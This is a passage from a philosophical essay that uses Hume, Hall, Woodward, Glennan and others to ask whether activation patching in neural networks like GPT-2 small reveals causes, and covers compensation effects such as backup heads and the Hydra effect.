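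The formal match alone does not show that a network's equations describe causes. We can convert a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit with the equation $F = 1.8C + 32$, draw this as a graph with an arrow from $C$ to $F$, and even override $F$. But the Celsius temperature does not cause the Fahrenheit temperature, because they are the same temperature on two scales. A graph describes causes only if its arrows correspond to what would happen in some system if someone changed one thing and let the rest follow. A neural network's graph meets this condition when a chip runs the network, but we know that from experience with chips and could not have learned it from the graph alone.

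Someone can also know a network's equations without knowing what a patch will do, just as someone can know the axioms of geometry without knowing every theorem. Hume thought the main difficulty in mathematics was the length of its arguments. GPT-2 small has about 124 million weights, and a person doing one multiplication a second without stopping would need roughly four years to process a single-token prompt. Researchers instead use a computer to work out the effect of a patch, and they trust the answer because computers have been reliable.

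Hume describes this kind of trust in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of the *Treatise*. The rules of mathematics are certain, he writes, but people make mistakes when they apply them. He concludes that we should think of our reasoning as a cause whose usual effect is truth, and judge it by its record. Merchants adding up long accounts arrange them so that errors are less likely to survive, rather than relying on the certainty of numbers. Computer memory often stores extra digits for a similar reason, so that the machine can detect and correct a changed one.

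The need for such precautions grows with the length of the calculation. If a chip made one error in every million multiplications, a pass through GPT-2 small would contain more than 100 errors on average. For about a 99% chance of no errors, the rate would have to be below one in ten billion.

A patched run is an experiment on a machine, and a researcher who trusts the machine can use it to learn the result of a calculation. Hume's argument applies to the machine's behavior, since she learns from experience that it does what the program requires. But she may still learn something new from the calculation.

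She may still lack an explanation that people can understand, and a patch can test a proposed one. The Stanford researchers imagine a network that adds three numbers. Someone suspects that it adds the first two, stores their sum in one hidden unit, and then adds the third. To test this, she runs the network on 1, 3, 5 but replaces the unit's activation with its value on 4, 5, 6. If she is right, the unit now carries 9, and the network will answer 14. If the unit carries only the first number, the network will answer 12. The weights determined the answer all along, but she did not know it until she ran the patch, and the result could have refuted her hypothesis.

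A claim about every possible prompt is harder to establish, even though the weights determine the result for each one. The formula $n^2 + n + 41$ gives a prime number for every whole number $n$ from 0 to 39, but for 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 times 41. Each of these results is a relation of ideas, yet someone who had tested only the first 40 numbers might have expected the pattern to continue. A researcher who has patched a network on thousands of prompts takes the same kind of risk when she generalises to the rest, even if her computer computes every result correctly.

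### Whether computational explanation is causal

Some philosophers think that explanations of a network's outputs are not causal. Buijsman, in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, argues that a machine learning system is an abstract object. It is defined mathematically and, like other software, is not identical to any run on a particular computer. The system and the run give the same answers only if the code has no bugs and the hardware does not malfunction, which Buijsman takes as a sign that they are different things. On this view, an explanation of the software should not, strictly speaking, refer to causes.

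Buijsman wants to keep interventions, so he restates Woodward's conditions without the word "cause" and finds that changes to a machine learning system can meet them. The resulting dependence is counterfactual but not causal. Such dependence is puzzling in pure mathematics, where the supposition may be impossible, as when we ask what would follow if 2 + 2 were 5. Buijsman borrows an account that appeals to impossible worlds. Patching does not need impossible worlds. With inputs 1 and 2, the sum $s$ could not have been 7, but we can ask what $2s$ is when $s$ is 7 without supposing anything impossible. The question is even simpler on a chip, because the software just writes a 7 into memory.

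The direction of causation is a harder problem for the mathematical reading. Since $Y = 2s$ implies $s = Y/2$, we can infer that $s$ was 7 from an output of 14 as surely as we can infer the output from $s$. But if someone overwrites the output with 20 after the run, $s$ stays at 7. Buijsman thinks that explanations of machine learning systems get their direction from the link with physical implementations. This seems right, and it is a reason to include the implementation when asking what causes an output.

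Geiger and colleagues defend the causal reading by arguing that computational explanation is a kind of causal explanation, because it identifies what makes a difference to a system's behaviour and what would have happened if things had been different. Programmers already talk about causes when they look for bugs. Geiger and colleagues add that Alan Turing's analysis of computation was compelling partly because he described a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, with each state leading to the next.

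Their definition of implementation, however, relates one abstract causal model to another, so it applies to a brain or a chip only after someone has described it mathematically. We can use the definition to check whether a network's program matches a simpler algorithm, but to connect the program with the chip we need something like Chalmers's definition. Miłkowski, in *Beyond Formal Structure*, thinks that even Chalmers's definition is not enough, because physical computers have causal structure that the standard formal models of computation leave out.

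Geiger and colleagues name the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini, along with Anna-Mari Rusanen and Otto Lappi, as opponents of the causal reading. Piccinini's disagreement seems narrower than this suggests. According to *Review of Physical Computation*, he treats computational explanation as a special case of mechanistic explanation. In his view, a physical system computes only if it has the function of manipulating something according to a rule, which is a requirement in addition to causal structure. According to the Brains Blog, an abstract description of a computer is, for him, a description of the physical system with details left out. If so, "this activation changed the output" is a statement about the chip that omits the voltages.

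Rusanen and Lappi, in *The Limits of Mechanistic Explanation in Neurocognitive Sciences*, accept mechanistic explanations of how a system carries out an algorithm. Their objection concerns what the vision scientist David Marr called the computational level, which specifies what task a system performs and why its way of doing so is appropriate. Marr's example was the Necker cube, a line drawing that seems to flip between two orientations. Part of the explanation may be a brain network with two stable states. But Marr thought a good explanation must also mention that the drawing has two equally plausible three-dimensional interpretations, which is a fact about geometry and not a cause of neural activity.

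The same kind of explanation works for language models. If someone asks why some heads in GPT-2 small steer attention away from the repeated name, we can answer that the other name is the right one. That is a good answer, but it is closer to Aristotle's final cause than to an efficient cause. To explain how the task came to shape the heads, we have to give a causal history of the training. Rusanen and Lappi are right that causes inside the network do not answer every question about it. But their argument does not challenge the causal answer to why the model gave a certain output, which is usually what a researcher who patches a head wants to know.

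*Limitative computational explanations* describes another type of explanation that is not causal, which explains why a computer cannot solve a certain problem. A small example is the task of telling whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, are equal. No single weighted sum can do this. Suppose that $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$ were positive when the inputs match and zero or negative otherwise. Adding the two matching cases, and then the two others, gives

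$$b + (w_1 + w_2 + b) > 0, \qquad (w_1 + b) + (w_2 + b) \le 0$$

Both sums equal $w_1 + w_2 + 2b$, which cannot be both positive and not positive. This explains why a network of this type needs an intermediate layer to do the task, and the explanation holds necessarily. But because it applies to every such network, we cannot use it to identify which activation made a difference to a particular output.

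Richmond (2022), in *How Computation Explains*, argues that computational explanations help cognitive scientists build clear models of the causal structures they are looking for, and that we can understand how without a metaphysical account of what computation is. The same could be true of explanations in interpretability. That would justify calling a patched activation a cause in Woodward's sense, but it would not supply the necessity Hume was looking for.

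### Causes, effects and two descriptions of one thing

Hume can answer the apparent exception with his claim that every effect is distinct from its cause. If we can derive one thing from another by thought alone, they are not distinct as a cause and its effect must be. The number 14 is just double 7, and doubling 7 does not bring it into being. The patterns of charge that represent 7 and 14 in a chip are distinct, and one comes before the other, but we could not derive the later pattern from the earlier one without experience of chips.

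The requirement of distinctness also rules out some causal claims about networks that would otherwise look well supported. Researchers often describe the same layer both in terms of its neurons and in terms of directions in the space of activations. Suppose that a layer has two neurons, with activations $a_1$ and $a_2$. We can describe its state equally well by how far it extends along two directions:

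$$z_1 = 0.6a_1 + 0.8a_2, \qquad z_2 = -0.8a_1 + 0.6a_2$$

If the neurons' activations are 10 and 5, then $z_1$ is 10 and $z_2$ is −5. It is tempting to say that the neurons cause the activity along the first direction, since $z_1$ would have been different if either neuron had been different. But we can also calculate the neurons from the directions:

$$a_1 = 0.6z_1 - 0.8z_2, \qquad a_2 = 0.8z_1 + 0.6z_2$$

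By the same reasoning, the directions would also cause the neurons' activity, but the two cannot cause each other at the same moment. They are one state described in two ways, like a temperature given in Celsius and in Fahrenheit.

Interventions lead to the same conclusion. To reduce $z_1$ from 10 to 5 while keeping $z_2$ at −5, a researcher has to change the neurons' activations from 10 and 5 to 7 and 1. No intervention could change $z_1$ without changing at least one neuron, because $z_1$ consists only of the neurons' activations. Geiger and colleagues call this kind of change of description a translation and treat the two versions as causally equivalent.

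The neurons help explain the activity along a direction in the way that parts explain a whole. Rusanen and Lappi give the example of a heart, whose contracting fibres explain how it pumps. The fibres' organised contraction is the pumping, not an earlier event that causes it.

If researchers attach a second program that reads the neurons, calculates $z_1$ and stores the result, however, the stored number is distinct from the neurons and partly caused by them. The features in Lindsey and colleagues' substitute for the neuron layers get their values this way. The original network doesn't perform this step, so a causal connection between neurons and a stored feature value belongs to the researchers' tool.

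In a physical run of a network, activity in one layer is distinct from activity in another, so a direction in one layer can be a cause of activity in a later layer and of the output. The neurons that make up the direction can also be causes of the output. But if a patch along the direction changes the answer, the researcher has changed one state of the layer, which she can describe in terms of the direction or the neurons, so she has not found two separate causes.

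## Whether causes produce their effects or only make a difference to them

A successful patch shows that a model would have given a different answer if one of its activations had been different, but not that the activation produced the answer. An event can depend on something that had no part in producing it. A cause can also produce an event that would have happened anyway.

### Two rocks and a bomber

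In an example from Hall's *Two Concepts of Causation*, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Both have perfect aim, but Suzy throws a split second earlier, and her rock shatters the bottle before Billy's gets there. Her throw produced the shattering and was plainly a cause of it, but the shattering did not depend on her throw, because Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle anyway.

Hall uses a variation, which he credits to the philosopher Stephen Yablo, to answer the objection that Billy's rock would have broken the bottle slightly later or into different pieces. In this version, Billy throws a "smart rock" with sensors, an engine and instructions to make the bottle break exactly when and how it actually does. Suzy's throw breaks the bottle in exactly that way, so the smart rock never intervenes. She still broke the bottle, although nothing about the shattering would have been different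 without her.

Dependence can also occur without production. Suzy is now flying a bomber, and Billy is escorting her in a fighter. Hundreds of miles from her, he shoots down an enemy pilot who would otherwise have shot her down. The bombing would not have happened without Billy's shot, but nothing travels from the shot to her plane, and she never notices it. Hall calls this double prevention, because Billy prevents something that would have prevented the bombing.

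Hall thinks three principles are true of production:

- Transitivity: if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C.
- Locality: a chain of events without gaps in space or time connects a cause to its effect.
- Intrinsicness: given the laws of nature, whether a sequence of events is causal depends on the sequence itself and not on its surroundings.

Suzy's throw fits all of them. It set the rock moving, the rock crossed the space to the bottle, and the same would have happened if Billy had stayed at home.

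Dependence conflicts with transitivity, locality and intrinsicness. Suppose Billy runs to stop Suzy from breaking a window, trips over a root and arrives too late. If he hadn't run, he wouldn't have tripped, and if he hadn't tripped, he would have stopped her. By transitivity, his attempt to save the window helped to break it, which is absurd. The bomber case violates locality, because no chain of events links Billy's shot to the bombing. It also violates intrinsicness. If the enemy's commanders had been about to call their pilot home, the shot, the crash and the bombing could have happened exactly as before, but the bombing would not have depended on the shot.

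Hall concludes that we use "cause" for two different relations. He considers production more central, but thinks dependence is what matters when we decide what to do. For example, a bad player who cares only about the team's winning should stay on the bench, even though she can help produce a win only by playing.

Believing in production does not require believing in hidden powers. Hall sketches an analysis that uses only events and laws. A set of events at one time is sufficient for a later event if the laws would guarantee the later event even if nothing else happened at that time. In simple circumstances, exactly one such set has no superfluous members, and its members are the producers. Hall uses intrinsicness to extend this to messier circumstances. Suzy's throw counts as a producer because it matches a throw she might have made with Billy absent. Hall is much less sure of this analysis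 than of the distinction, but a follower of Hume who takes laws to be regularities could accept the analysis and agree with a believer in powers that Suzy broke the bottle.

### Double prevention in a network

Efficient causation, as Suárez understood it, is closer to production. An efficient cause acts, and Billy's shot does not act on Suzy or her bombs. A patch compares an output with what it would have been, so it measures dependence. A toy network with the structure of the bomber case shows how the two come apart:

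$$e = \text{ReLU}(t - c), \qquad Y = \text{ReLU}(a - e)$$

Here $a$ drives the output $Y$, $e$ can block it, and $c$ can block $e$. The input $t$ determines whether there is any threat for $c$ to block.

| Run | $t$ | $c$ | $e$ | $a$ | $Y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Threat, $c$ set to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| No threat | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| No threat, $c$ set to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

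In the two ordinary runs, $c$, $e$, $a$ and $Y$ have the same values, but setting $c$ to 0 changes the output in only one of them. The effect that a researcher attributes to $c$ therefore depends partly on $t$, which corresponds to the enemy's commanders. If she looked only at the runs with a threat, she would see the same change as in a network where $c$ determined the output directly, by the equation $Y = c$.

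A researcher also cannot safely infer a causal route by linking successful patches. In Woodward's example of two routes that cancel, $X$ makes a difference to $Z$ and $Z$ makes a difference to $Y$, but changing $X$ alone does not change $Y$. Like Suzy, a component can also produce a result without making a difference to it, because backup components would have supplied the same answer.

Whether $c$ merely prevents a preventer depends on the level at which we describe the system. In the network, $e$ is 0 and seems to do nothing, but in the chip, 0 is a definite pattern of electrical charges, which the processor reads like any other number. Hall describes a similar case, a unit that fires only when it receives two signals. If we describe the unit as a whole, both signals help to produce the firing, but inside the unit, one signal might only stop something that would have blocked the other.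 Hall suggests that judgements about production are relative to a level of description. A researcher who says that an activation produced an output therefore has to make clear whether she means a step in the program or an event in the chip.

### Powers and necessitating laws

Anyone who thinks production is more than a regularity needs an answer to Hume, who looked for a power in the cause and found none. Defenders of powers reply that we can infer what we cannot observe, as scientists inferred atoms from their effects. They say we can infer fire's power to burn because it explains why flames keep burning things. Hume would object that we can imagine a flame that burns nothing. Defenders answer that we can also imagine water that contains no hydrogen, although no such water could exist. Likewise, if the power to burn is part of what fire is, something without it would only look like fire.

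Nancy Cartwright treats powers, which she calls capacities, as more fundamental than laws. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, she argues that the usual conception of a law of nature is a fiction that describes a search for capacities and "nomological machines". A nomological machine is an arrangement stable enough for capacities to produce regular behaviour. A computer chip is an unusually good example, since engineers design it to keep out almost everything that might interfere.

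Molière mocked explanations that appeal to powers with a doctor who says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, turn this into an objection about evidence. We know that aspirin has the capacity to relieve headaches only because we know that it relieves them. If so, we cannot cite a power as evidence of production, because we infer the power from the production. Saying that a head in GPT-2 small has the power to raise the score of "Mary" adds nothing to the finding that it does. The power also could not belong to the activation alone, because the same activation values would have a different effect in a network with different weights.

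The philosopher David Armstrong held that laws of nature connect causes to their effects. Suppose every sphere of solid gold or enriched uranium in the universe is less than a mile wide. The fact about gold is an accident, but enriched uranium would explode long before it could be built up into a mile-wide sphere. Armstrong explained the difference by taking a law to be a relation between properties. If having property $F$ necessitates having property $G$, written $N(F, G)$, then everything that is $F$ is also $G$, and the law explains the regularity. He thought these relations were contingent, so he could agree with Hume that we learn laws only from experience.

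David Lewis asked why the regularity should follow from the relation. Calling the relation "necessitation" doesn't make it necessitate anything, he argued, any more than being called Armstrong gives a man mighty biceps. Armstrong could reply that we should accept the relation because it explains the regularities, but he would still have to say how it explains them. Armstrong's laws would also apply to a network only indirectly. No law of nature connects Texas with Austin, or the numbers 7 and 14. The relevant laws concern charge in silicon, and a patch does not test those.

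### Causing that we can observe

Elizabeth Anscombe thought Hume had misdescribed what we observe. In *Causality and Determination* (1971), she points out that a language can contain many causal verbs, such as "scrape", "push", "carry" and "burn", before it has the general word "cause". People use these verbs to report what they see. Someone who watches a knife go through a loaf sees it cut the bread. If Hume asks for a further impression of the knife's power, Anscombe can answer that cutting is already a kind of causing, so there is nothing further to look for.

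Anscombe also denied that causes have to necessitate their effects. In her view, all causes have in common that their effects derive from them. A man may catch a disease from a friend even though he could have met the friend and stayed well, and a doctor can find out where he caught it without finding out that he had to catch it. If she is right, an experiment may establish that a cause produced its effect without establishing that it necessitated it. The sceptical argument drawn from al-Ghazali, Malebranche and Hume then fails, because it relies on the false premise that a cause produces its effect only if it necessitates it.

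In the 1940s, the psychologist Albert Michotte showed people a coloured shape that moved until it reached a second shape and then stopped. The second shape then moved off. People reported seeing the first shape launch the second, although neither did anything to the other. Anscombe could fairly reply that an illusion of pushing doesn't prove that we never see pushing. But we need some way to settle doubtful cases, and "derives from" can't provide one because it is too close in meaning to "is an effect of".

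Anscombe contrasts verbs that report observations, such as "scrape", with "infect", which expresses a causal hypothesis. When researchers write that a head "copies" or "suppresses" a name, they seem to be reporting an observation, but they are expressing a causal hypothesis. Wang and colleagues inferred, rather than observed, that head 9.9 copied "Mary", based on where the head attended, what it would write and what happened when they patched it. Anscombe's arguments remove an obstacle to calling the head a cause, but the evidence that it is one has to come from experiments like theirs.

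### Processes and activities

The philosopher Wesley Salmon tried to explain production without any unobservable tie, by asking whether a process can transmit a mark. In his example, a rotating lamp in the middle of a round building casts a spot of light that runs along the wall. A red filter in front of the lamp makes the beam red from there to the wall. A piece of red glass fixed to the wall turns the spot red only while the spot crosses it. Only the beam transmits a mark, so by this test only the beam is a causal process. Salmon could reply to Hume that transmitting a mark just means that the mark is present at each later point without anyone adding it again.

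This account needed a counterfactual, that the beam would have stayed white without the filter, and Salmon had hoped to avoid counterfactuals. He later adopted a version of Phil Dowe's theory, which relies on quantities that are conserved in physics, such as energy, momentum and electric charge. In this theory, a causal process is the history of an object that has such a quantity, and a causal interaction is a meeting in which objects exchange some of it. For example, one billiard ball causes another to move by giving it momentum.

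Something can be physically connected to an effect without explaining it. A player chalks her cue, some of the chalk rubs off on the white ball, and the white ball knocks the black into a pocket. The chalk travels along the same process as the momentum, but it doesn't explain why the black ball went in. The same is true of $A$ in the toy network with the equation $Y = 0 \cdot A + 2B - 1$. A processor computing this reads $A$, multiplies it by 0 and adds the result, so a physical process runs from the stored value of $A$ to the output, just as one runs from $B$. Dowe's theory gives no reason to treat them differently, whereas patching shows that only $B$ makes a difference to the output.

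Machamer and colleagues have a related complaint. They allow that exchanges of conserved quantities may be all there is to some interactions in physics, but argue that biologists know much more about how things produce changes. They define mechanisms as entities and activities organised so that they produce regular changes from a starting condition to a finishing one. When one nerve cell signals to another, for example, it releases molecules that cross a gap and bind to receptors on the other cell, changing its voltage. The molecules and receptors are entities, and releasing and binding are activities. Following Anscombe, Machamer and colleagues treat "cause" as a general word that scientists make specific with verbs such as "release" and "bind".

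Machamer and colleagues answer Hume by saying that a mechanism has no gaps between its stages for a secret power to fill. In a mechanism drawn as $A \rightarrow B \rightarrow C$, each arrow stands for an activity, and someone who can't name the activity hasn't finished the explanation. A Humean will ask what an activity such as binding is, apart from one arrangement of charged molecules regularly following another. Machamer and colleagues say that activities produce change and explain how to tell them apart, for instance by their rate and range. But this assumes that production exists, so it will not persuade someone who doubts that it does.

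Their demand is still useful in interpretability research. An arrow in a causal model means only that one variable depends on another. In the circuit for the sentences about Mary and John, "attending" and "copying" describe the activity behind some of the arrows, but the description has gaps because the circuit leaves out the neuron layers, which the task also needs. Binding and diffusing are different kinds of change, but every step in the program is arithmetic, and "copying" describes what thousands of multiplications and additions do together.

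### Mechanisms down to the lowest level

In *Mechanisms and the Nature of Causation*, Glennan (1996) bases causation on mechanisms, holding that two events are causally related when a mechanism connects them. He defines a mechanism as a complex system whose parts interact according to direct causal laws to produce a behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his thesis as the claim that mechanisms are the secret connection between cause and effect that Hume was looking for.

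For example, someone who knows only that a doorbell rings whenever a person presses the button has observed a regularity. If she opens the casing, she finds that the button closes a circuit, the current magnetises a coil, and the coil pulls a hammer against the bell. These parts are the connection between the pressing and the ringing. She can look at them and break the connection by cutting a wire.

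Glennan also uses mechanisms to explain the necessity that distinguishes laws from accidental generalisations. Given how the parts of the doorbell are arranged and how each behaves, the bell has to ring. This necessity depends on the behaviour of the parts, so we can ask why a current magnetises a coil, and perhaps answer by describing a smaller mechanism. Glennan thinks mechanisms explain all laws except the fundamental laws of physics.

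At the lowest level there are no smaller parts, so no mechanism connects the events. If causation always required a mechanism, fundamental events would not cause one another, and Glennan concedes that he has no account of causation at that level. He argues that this doesn't undermine his account of causation at higher levels, which is plausible for many purposes. An electrician can establish that the button is connected to the bell without knowing the fundamental physics of electrons.

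But Hume had already met a similar proposal when he considered the nerves and muscles between the will and the arm, which he regarded as only further events in the series. If we go down far enough in the doorbell, we reach links that have no mechanism. If the fundamental events at that level merely follow one another with perfect regularity, then the ringing follows the pressing in the same way, with more steps in between. If they instead produce one another, then some production does not consist in a mechanism. Glennan's theory explains very well how to tell a connected pair of events from a coincidence, but it leaves Hume's question open for the fundamental events.

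The steps from city to state and from state to capital can be broken down into features and heads, and those into weighted sums and ReLUs. Multiplication is a basic step only for the programmer, since nothing in the program explains how multiplying 7 by 2 gives 14. The chip multiplies with a circuit made of transistors, and different chips use different circuits. By Glennan's standard, then, a mechanism connects a stored activation with the output that the chip computes from it. We know this from the engineers who designed the chip, and patching adds nothing to what they know about how it multiplies.

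Psillos (2003), in *A Glimpse of the Secret Connexion*, argues that every mechanism requires counterfactuals about its parts. The current and the coil interact, rather than merely sit side by side, only if the coil would not have pulled the hammer without the current. At the lowest level, however, counterfactuals are true without any mechanism, so Psillos concludes that counterfactual dependence is more basic than mechanism. A mechanist can answer that each counterfactual about a part holds because of a smaller mechanism inside it, but this answer fails at the lowest level, where there are no smaller mechanisms.

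Woodward agrees that mechanists need counterfactuals. As Waskan reports in *Mechanistic explanation at the limit*, Woodward argues that without them mechanists cannot make sense of claims that the parts interact, or of causal explanations that people give before they know the mechanism. Doctors rightly said that aspirin relieved pain long before anyone knew how. Woodward defines a mechanism through interventions. The behaviour of each part must follow a generalisation that continues to hold when someone intervenes on the part's inputs, it must be possible to change one part's behaviour without changing the others', and together these generalisations must imply how the whole would respond. A neural network's program meets these conditions almost perfectly. When a researcher overrides one activation, every other equation stays the same.

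Raffaella Campaner, in *Mechanisms and Counterfactuals*, denies that mechanisms are parasitic on counterfactuals and looks for a way for the two to coexist. Machamer and colleagues reverse Psillos's order, because they think the activities in a mechanism make counterfactuals about it true, without any need for laws. One such counterfactual is that if a single base in a stretch of DNA had been different, and the cell had built the protein as usual, the protein would have bound more tightly.

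Psillos better describes how researchers learn about networks. They find out what would change the output, and only then put together a mechanism. It is less clear that dependence is also more basic in nature. In the case of the two rocks, the shattering doesn't depend on any part of the path of Suzy's rock, because Billy's was on its way the whole time. To explain her throw's role through counterfactuals, we have to hold some fact fixed, such as that Billy's rock never touched the bottle. With that fixed, the bottle would have survived without her throw. But we seem to know which fact to hold fixed because we already know whose rock broke the bottle.

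### Production alone, or neither

Abrams, in *Productive Causation*, accepts Hall's distinction but reserves "causation" for production. Dependence matters to explanation, decisions and responsibility, and Abrams thinks philosophers have mistaken these for causation. If a gardener fails to water some plants and they die, their death depends on the gardener's omission, but it depends just as much on the King's failure to water them. Some philosophers conclude that the gardener's duty makes the gardener's omission the cause. Abrams replies that neither omission caused anything, and that the duty explains only why we blame the gardener.

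Abrams also objects to defending the dependence account by holding certain facts fixed. The choice of facts would make causation relative to a framework or to norms, but Abrams takes causation to be a relation in nature. Abrams instead proposes that every causal dependence depends on some productive process. For example, the bombing depended on Billy's shot only because bullets brought down a plane and Suzy flew on to her target.

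This would make patching indirect evidence of production. If a patch changes the output, some productive process must be at work in the machine, but the patched component may not be one of the producers. Its role might be like that of Billy's fighter. The problem with the view is that many ordinary causes work by double prevention. The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer points out that pulling a gun's trigger releases a catch that was holding back a spring. If double prevention does not count as production, then on this view the person who pulls the trigger does not cause the shot.

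John Norton (2021) thinks the whole dispute is about labels. In *The Metaphysics of Causation*, he argues that philosophers have never found a general truth about causes that restricts what science may discover. In the nineteenth century they identified causation with determinism. When quantum theory undermined determinism, they said that causes only raise the probability of their effects. Norton thinks this fails too, because some physical theories allow more than one future without assigning probabilities to them. He concludes that if a theory of causation adds no facts to those of science, we can learn from it only where its author will apply the word "cause".

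Unlike Hume, who saw only constant conjunction, Norton accepts that science has discovered real connections, such as the gravity of the sun and moon raising the tides. But he denies that calling this action "causal" adds a fact. Ohm's law states that the voltage across a conductor equals the current times the resistance, or $V = IR$. Thinking of the voltage as pushing the current through may make the law easier to use, but the equation already contains the law's full content. Norton finds the interventionist label more useful than most, because it marks the processes that we can manipulate.

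On this view, a researcher who reports the patch, the change in the output and the workings of the chip leaves nothing out by not saying "cause". That is good advice for writing up an experiment, but it settles less about production than it seems to, because Norton also writes that science has revealed "hidden powers and productive qualities". A believer in production could accept this description and say that Norton has conceded that causes produce their effects. Norton and Hume still disagree about whether the moon does anything to the sea, not just about the word "cause".

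### Whether the processor does all the producing

None of these philosophers discusses whether activations produce anything, but we can reconstruct an occasionalist argument that they do not, with the processor in the place of Malebranche's God:

1. A stored activation does nothing by itself. If the program stops, the number stays in memory and no output follows.
2. The processor fetches the number, multiplies it by a weight and stores the result. It would have done the same with any other number.
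3. Whatever performs an operation produces the result. Whatever only determines which result it will be is an occasion for the operation.
4. So the processor produces every later activation and the output, and the activations are only occasions.

An activation in a running machine is a physical state, though the argument is right that a number, as a mathematical object, produces nothing. One common type of memory stores each bit as charge, or a lack of it, in a capacitor. To read the bit, the chip connects the capacitor to a wire. A charged capacitor slightly raises the wire's voltage and an empty one slightly lowers it, and an amplifier turns this small change into a full signal. The capacitor exchanges charge with the wire, which is an interaction by Dowe's definition.

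The stored charge needs the rest of the chip to have any effect. Dry wood also needs oxygen and a spark to burn, and Hall counts all three among the causes of a forest fire. Like the activation, the processor is not self-sufficient, since it computes nothing without data and electricity.

Nearly all the energy in the amplified signal comes from the power supply, and the stored charge only controls where that energy goes. A defender of the argument might therefore say that the charge doesn't produce the output. But by this standard the processor doesn't produce it either, because its transistors also control energy from elsewhere. The producer would be the power station. The same standard implies that a finger on a trigger doesn't fire a gun.

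The comparison with God fails most clearly because the processor is not separate from the numbers it processes. Malebranche's God exists apart from created things and needs nothing from them, but a processor consists of transistors, and the voltages that represent the numbers determine which transistors conduct. While the chip is multiplying 7 by 2, the pattern for 7 is part of the processor's state. The argument therefore gives no good reason to deny that activations help to produce outputs, though the stored pattern does so together with the circuits that read it.

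Occasionalism does describe some things that computers do. In a video game of billiards, the screen shows the white ball touching the red ball, and then the red ball rolling away. The program draws both balls from positions stored in memory, so the picture of the white ball does not move the picture of the red one. If someone switches off the screen, the game goes on in the same way. The stored positions do affect the game, because the program reads them to work out what happens next. If someone overwrites the white ball's position before the program reads it, the red ball may never move.

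A researcher's screen may show an activation as a bright square that always appears before a certain answer. Painting over the square does not change the answer, but overwriting the stored activation may change it if the network still has to read that activation. The square could also become a cause if someone pointed a camera at the screen and fed the image back into the network, so the difference is not that one is a picture and the other a number.

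Even so, an activation can be read without mattering, like the value that the processor multiplies by 0. To establish that an activation helped to produce an answer, a researcher needs evidence from the program and the chip's design that the machine read it, and evidence that its value was relevant, which a patch can supply. Kutach and Koca's occasionalist will still say that the capacitor, the wire and the amplifier are like the balls on the screen, and that some deeper level of reality produces each of them in turn. We can test this suggestion in the video game by covering the screen and checking whether play continues, but nobody knows how to run an equivalent test on a chip.

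## When a patch misses a contributing component or activates an unused pathway

A patch can hide an activation's contribution to an answer or suggest a contribution it didn't make. If other parts of the network compensate for the change, the answer stays the same, and a component that contributed to it seems not to have. A patch can also create a state that no input would produce, and the answer may then change through a pathway that ordinary runs never use.

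### A unit that supplies the whole output without making a difference

Consider a network with one input and two units:

$$u_1 = x, \quad u_2 = \text{ReLU}(1 - u_1), \quad Y = u_1 + u_2$$

| Run on the input 1 | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $Y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $u_1$ set to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $u_1$ set to 0, $u_2$ held at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the ordinary run, $u_1$ supplies the whole output. If a researcher silences it, $u_2$ rises to 1 and the output doesn't change, so she might conclude that $u_1$ did nothing. If she also holds $u_2$ at 0, its value in the ordinary run, the output falls to 0 and she can see what $u_1$ contributed.

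The total effect of changing a component is the change in the output when everything after the component is free to respond. The direct effect is the change when the researcher holds all the other components at their values from the ordinary run:

$$\text{Total} = Y(u_1 \leftarrow 0) - Y = 1 - 1 = 0$$
$$\text{Direct} = Y(u_1 \leftarrow 0,\ u_2 \leftarrow 0) - Y = 0 - 1 = -1$$

Geiger and colleagues use the same terms for a change in a network's input. Here the change is to a component, and an ordinary patch measures its total effect.

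The two units are related in the same way as Suzy's and Billy's rocks. With the rocks, it was hard to say which facts to hold fixed without already knowing whose rock broke the bottle. In a network, a researcher can record the other components' values and hold them fixed while patching one component, which measures that component's direct effect. But a component that works only through later ones has no direct effect. The heads in GPT-2 small that steer the name movers' attention, for example, affect the output mainly through the name movers. The researcher therefore also needs to measure the total effect, by letting later components respond to the patch.

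### Compensation in language models

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared each layer's direct and total effects in Google DeepMind's 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla language model. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They estimated a layer's direct effect by calculating how much its output added to the logit of the model's top answer. They measured its total effect by replacing that output with the layer's output on other prompts and checking how far the logit fell.

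Replacing a layer's output also disturbs later layers that use it, so the researchers expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller. In one example, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer after they replaced the output of attention layer 18. Late layers of neurons that normally lower the top answer's score also lowered it less.

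Compensation was strongest in the middle of the network, where the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. For example, if a layer there adds 2 to the answer's logit, replacing its output lowers the logit by only about 0.6. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit between the direct effect and the compensation explained 92% of the variance.

In GPT-2 small, backup heads take over when the name mover heads are removed. Wang and colleagues suspected that the backup heads developed because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. Dropout can't be the general explanation, because Chinchilla also compensates for removed components and was trained without dropout.

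Backup heads are hard to find by removing one head at a time. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked 141 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, leaving out the three name movers. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one from the intact model placed a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. Ranking them by how much that effect grew once the name movers were removed raised this to 94%.

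It is puzzling that a network should be able to repair damage that never occurs in use. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it mostly isn't repairing anything. Some components always oppose what an earlier component contributes, and when a researcher removes the contribution, the opposition goes too. A small example is

$$w = -0.7u_1, \quad Y = u_1 + w$$

When $u_1$ is 1, the output is 0.3. Setting $u_1$ to 0 lowers the output to 0, so the total effect is −0.3, although the direct effect is −1. An experimenter would see 70% of the direct loss offset, even though no backup has switched on.

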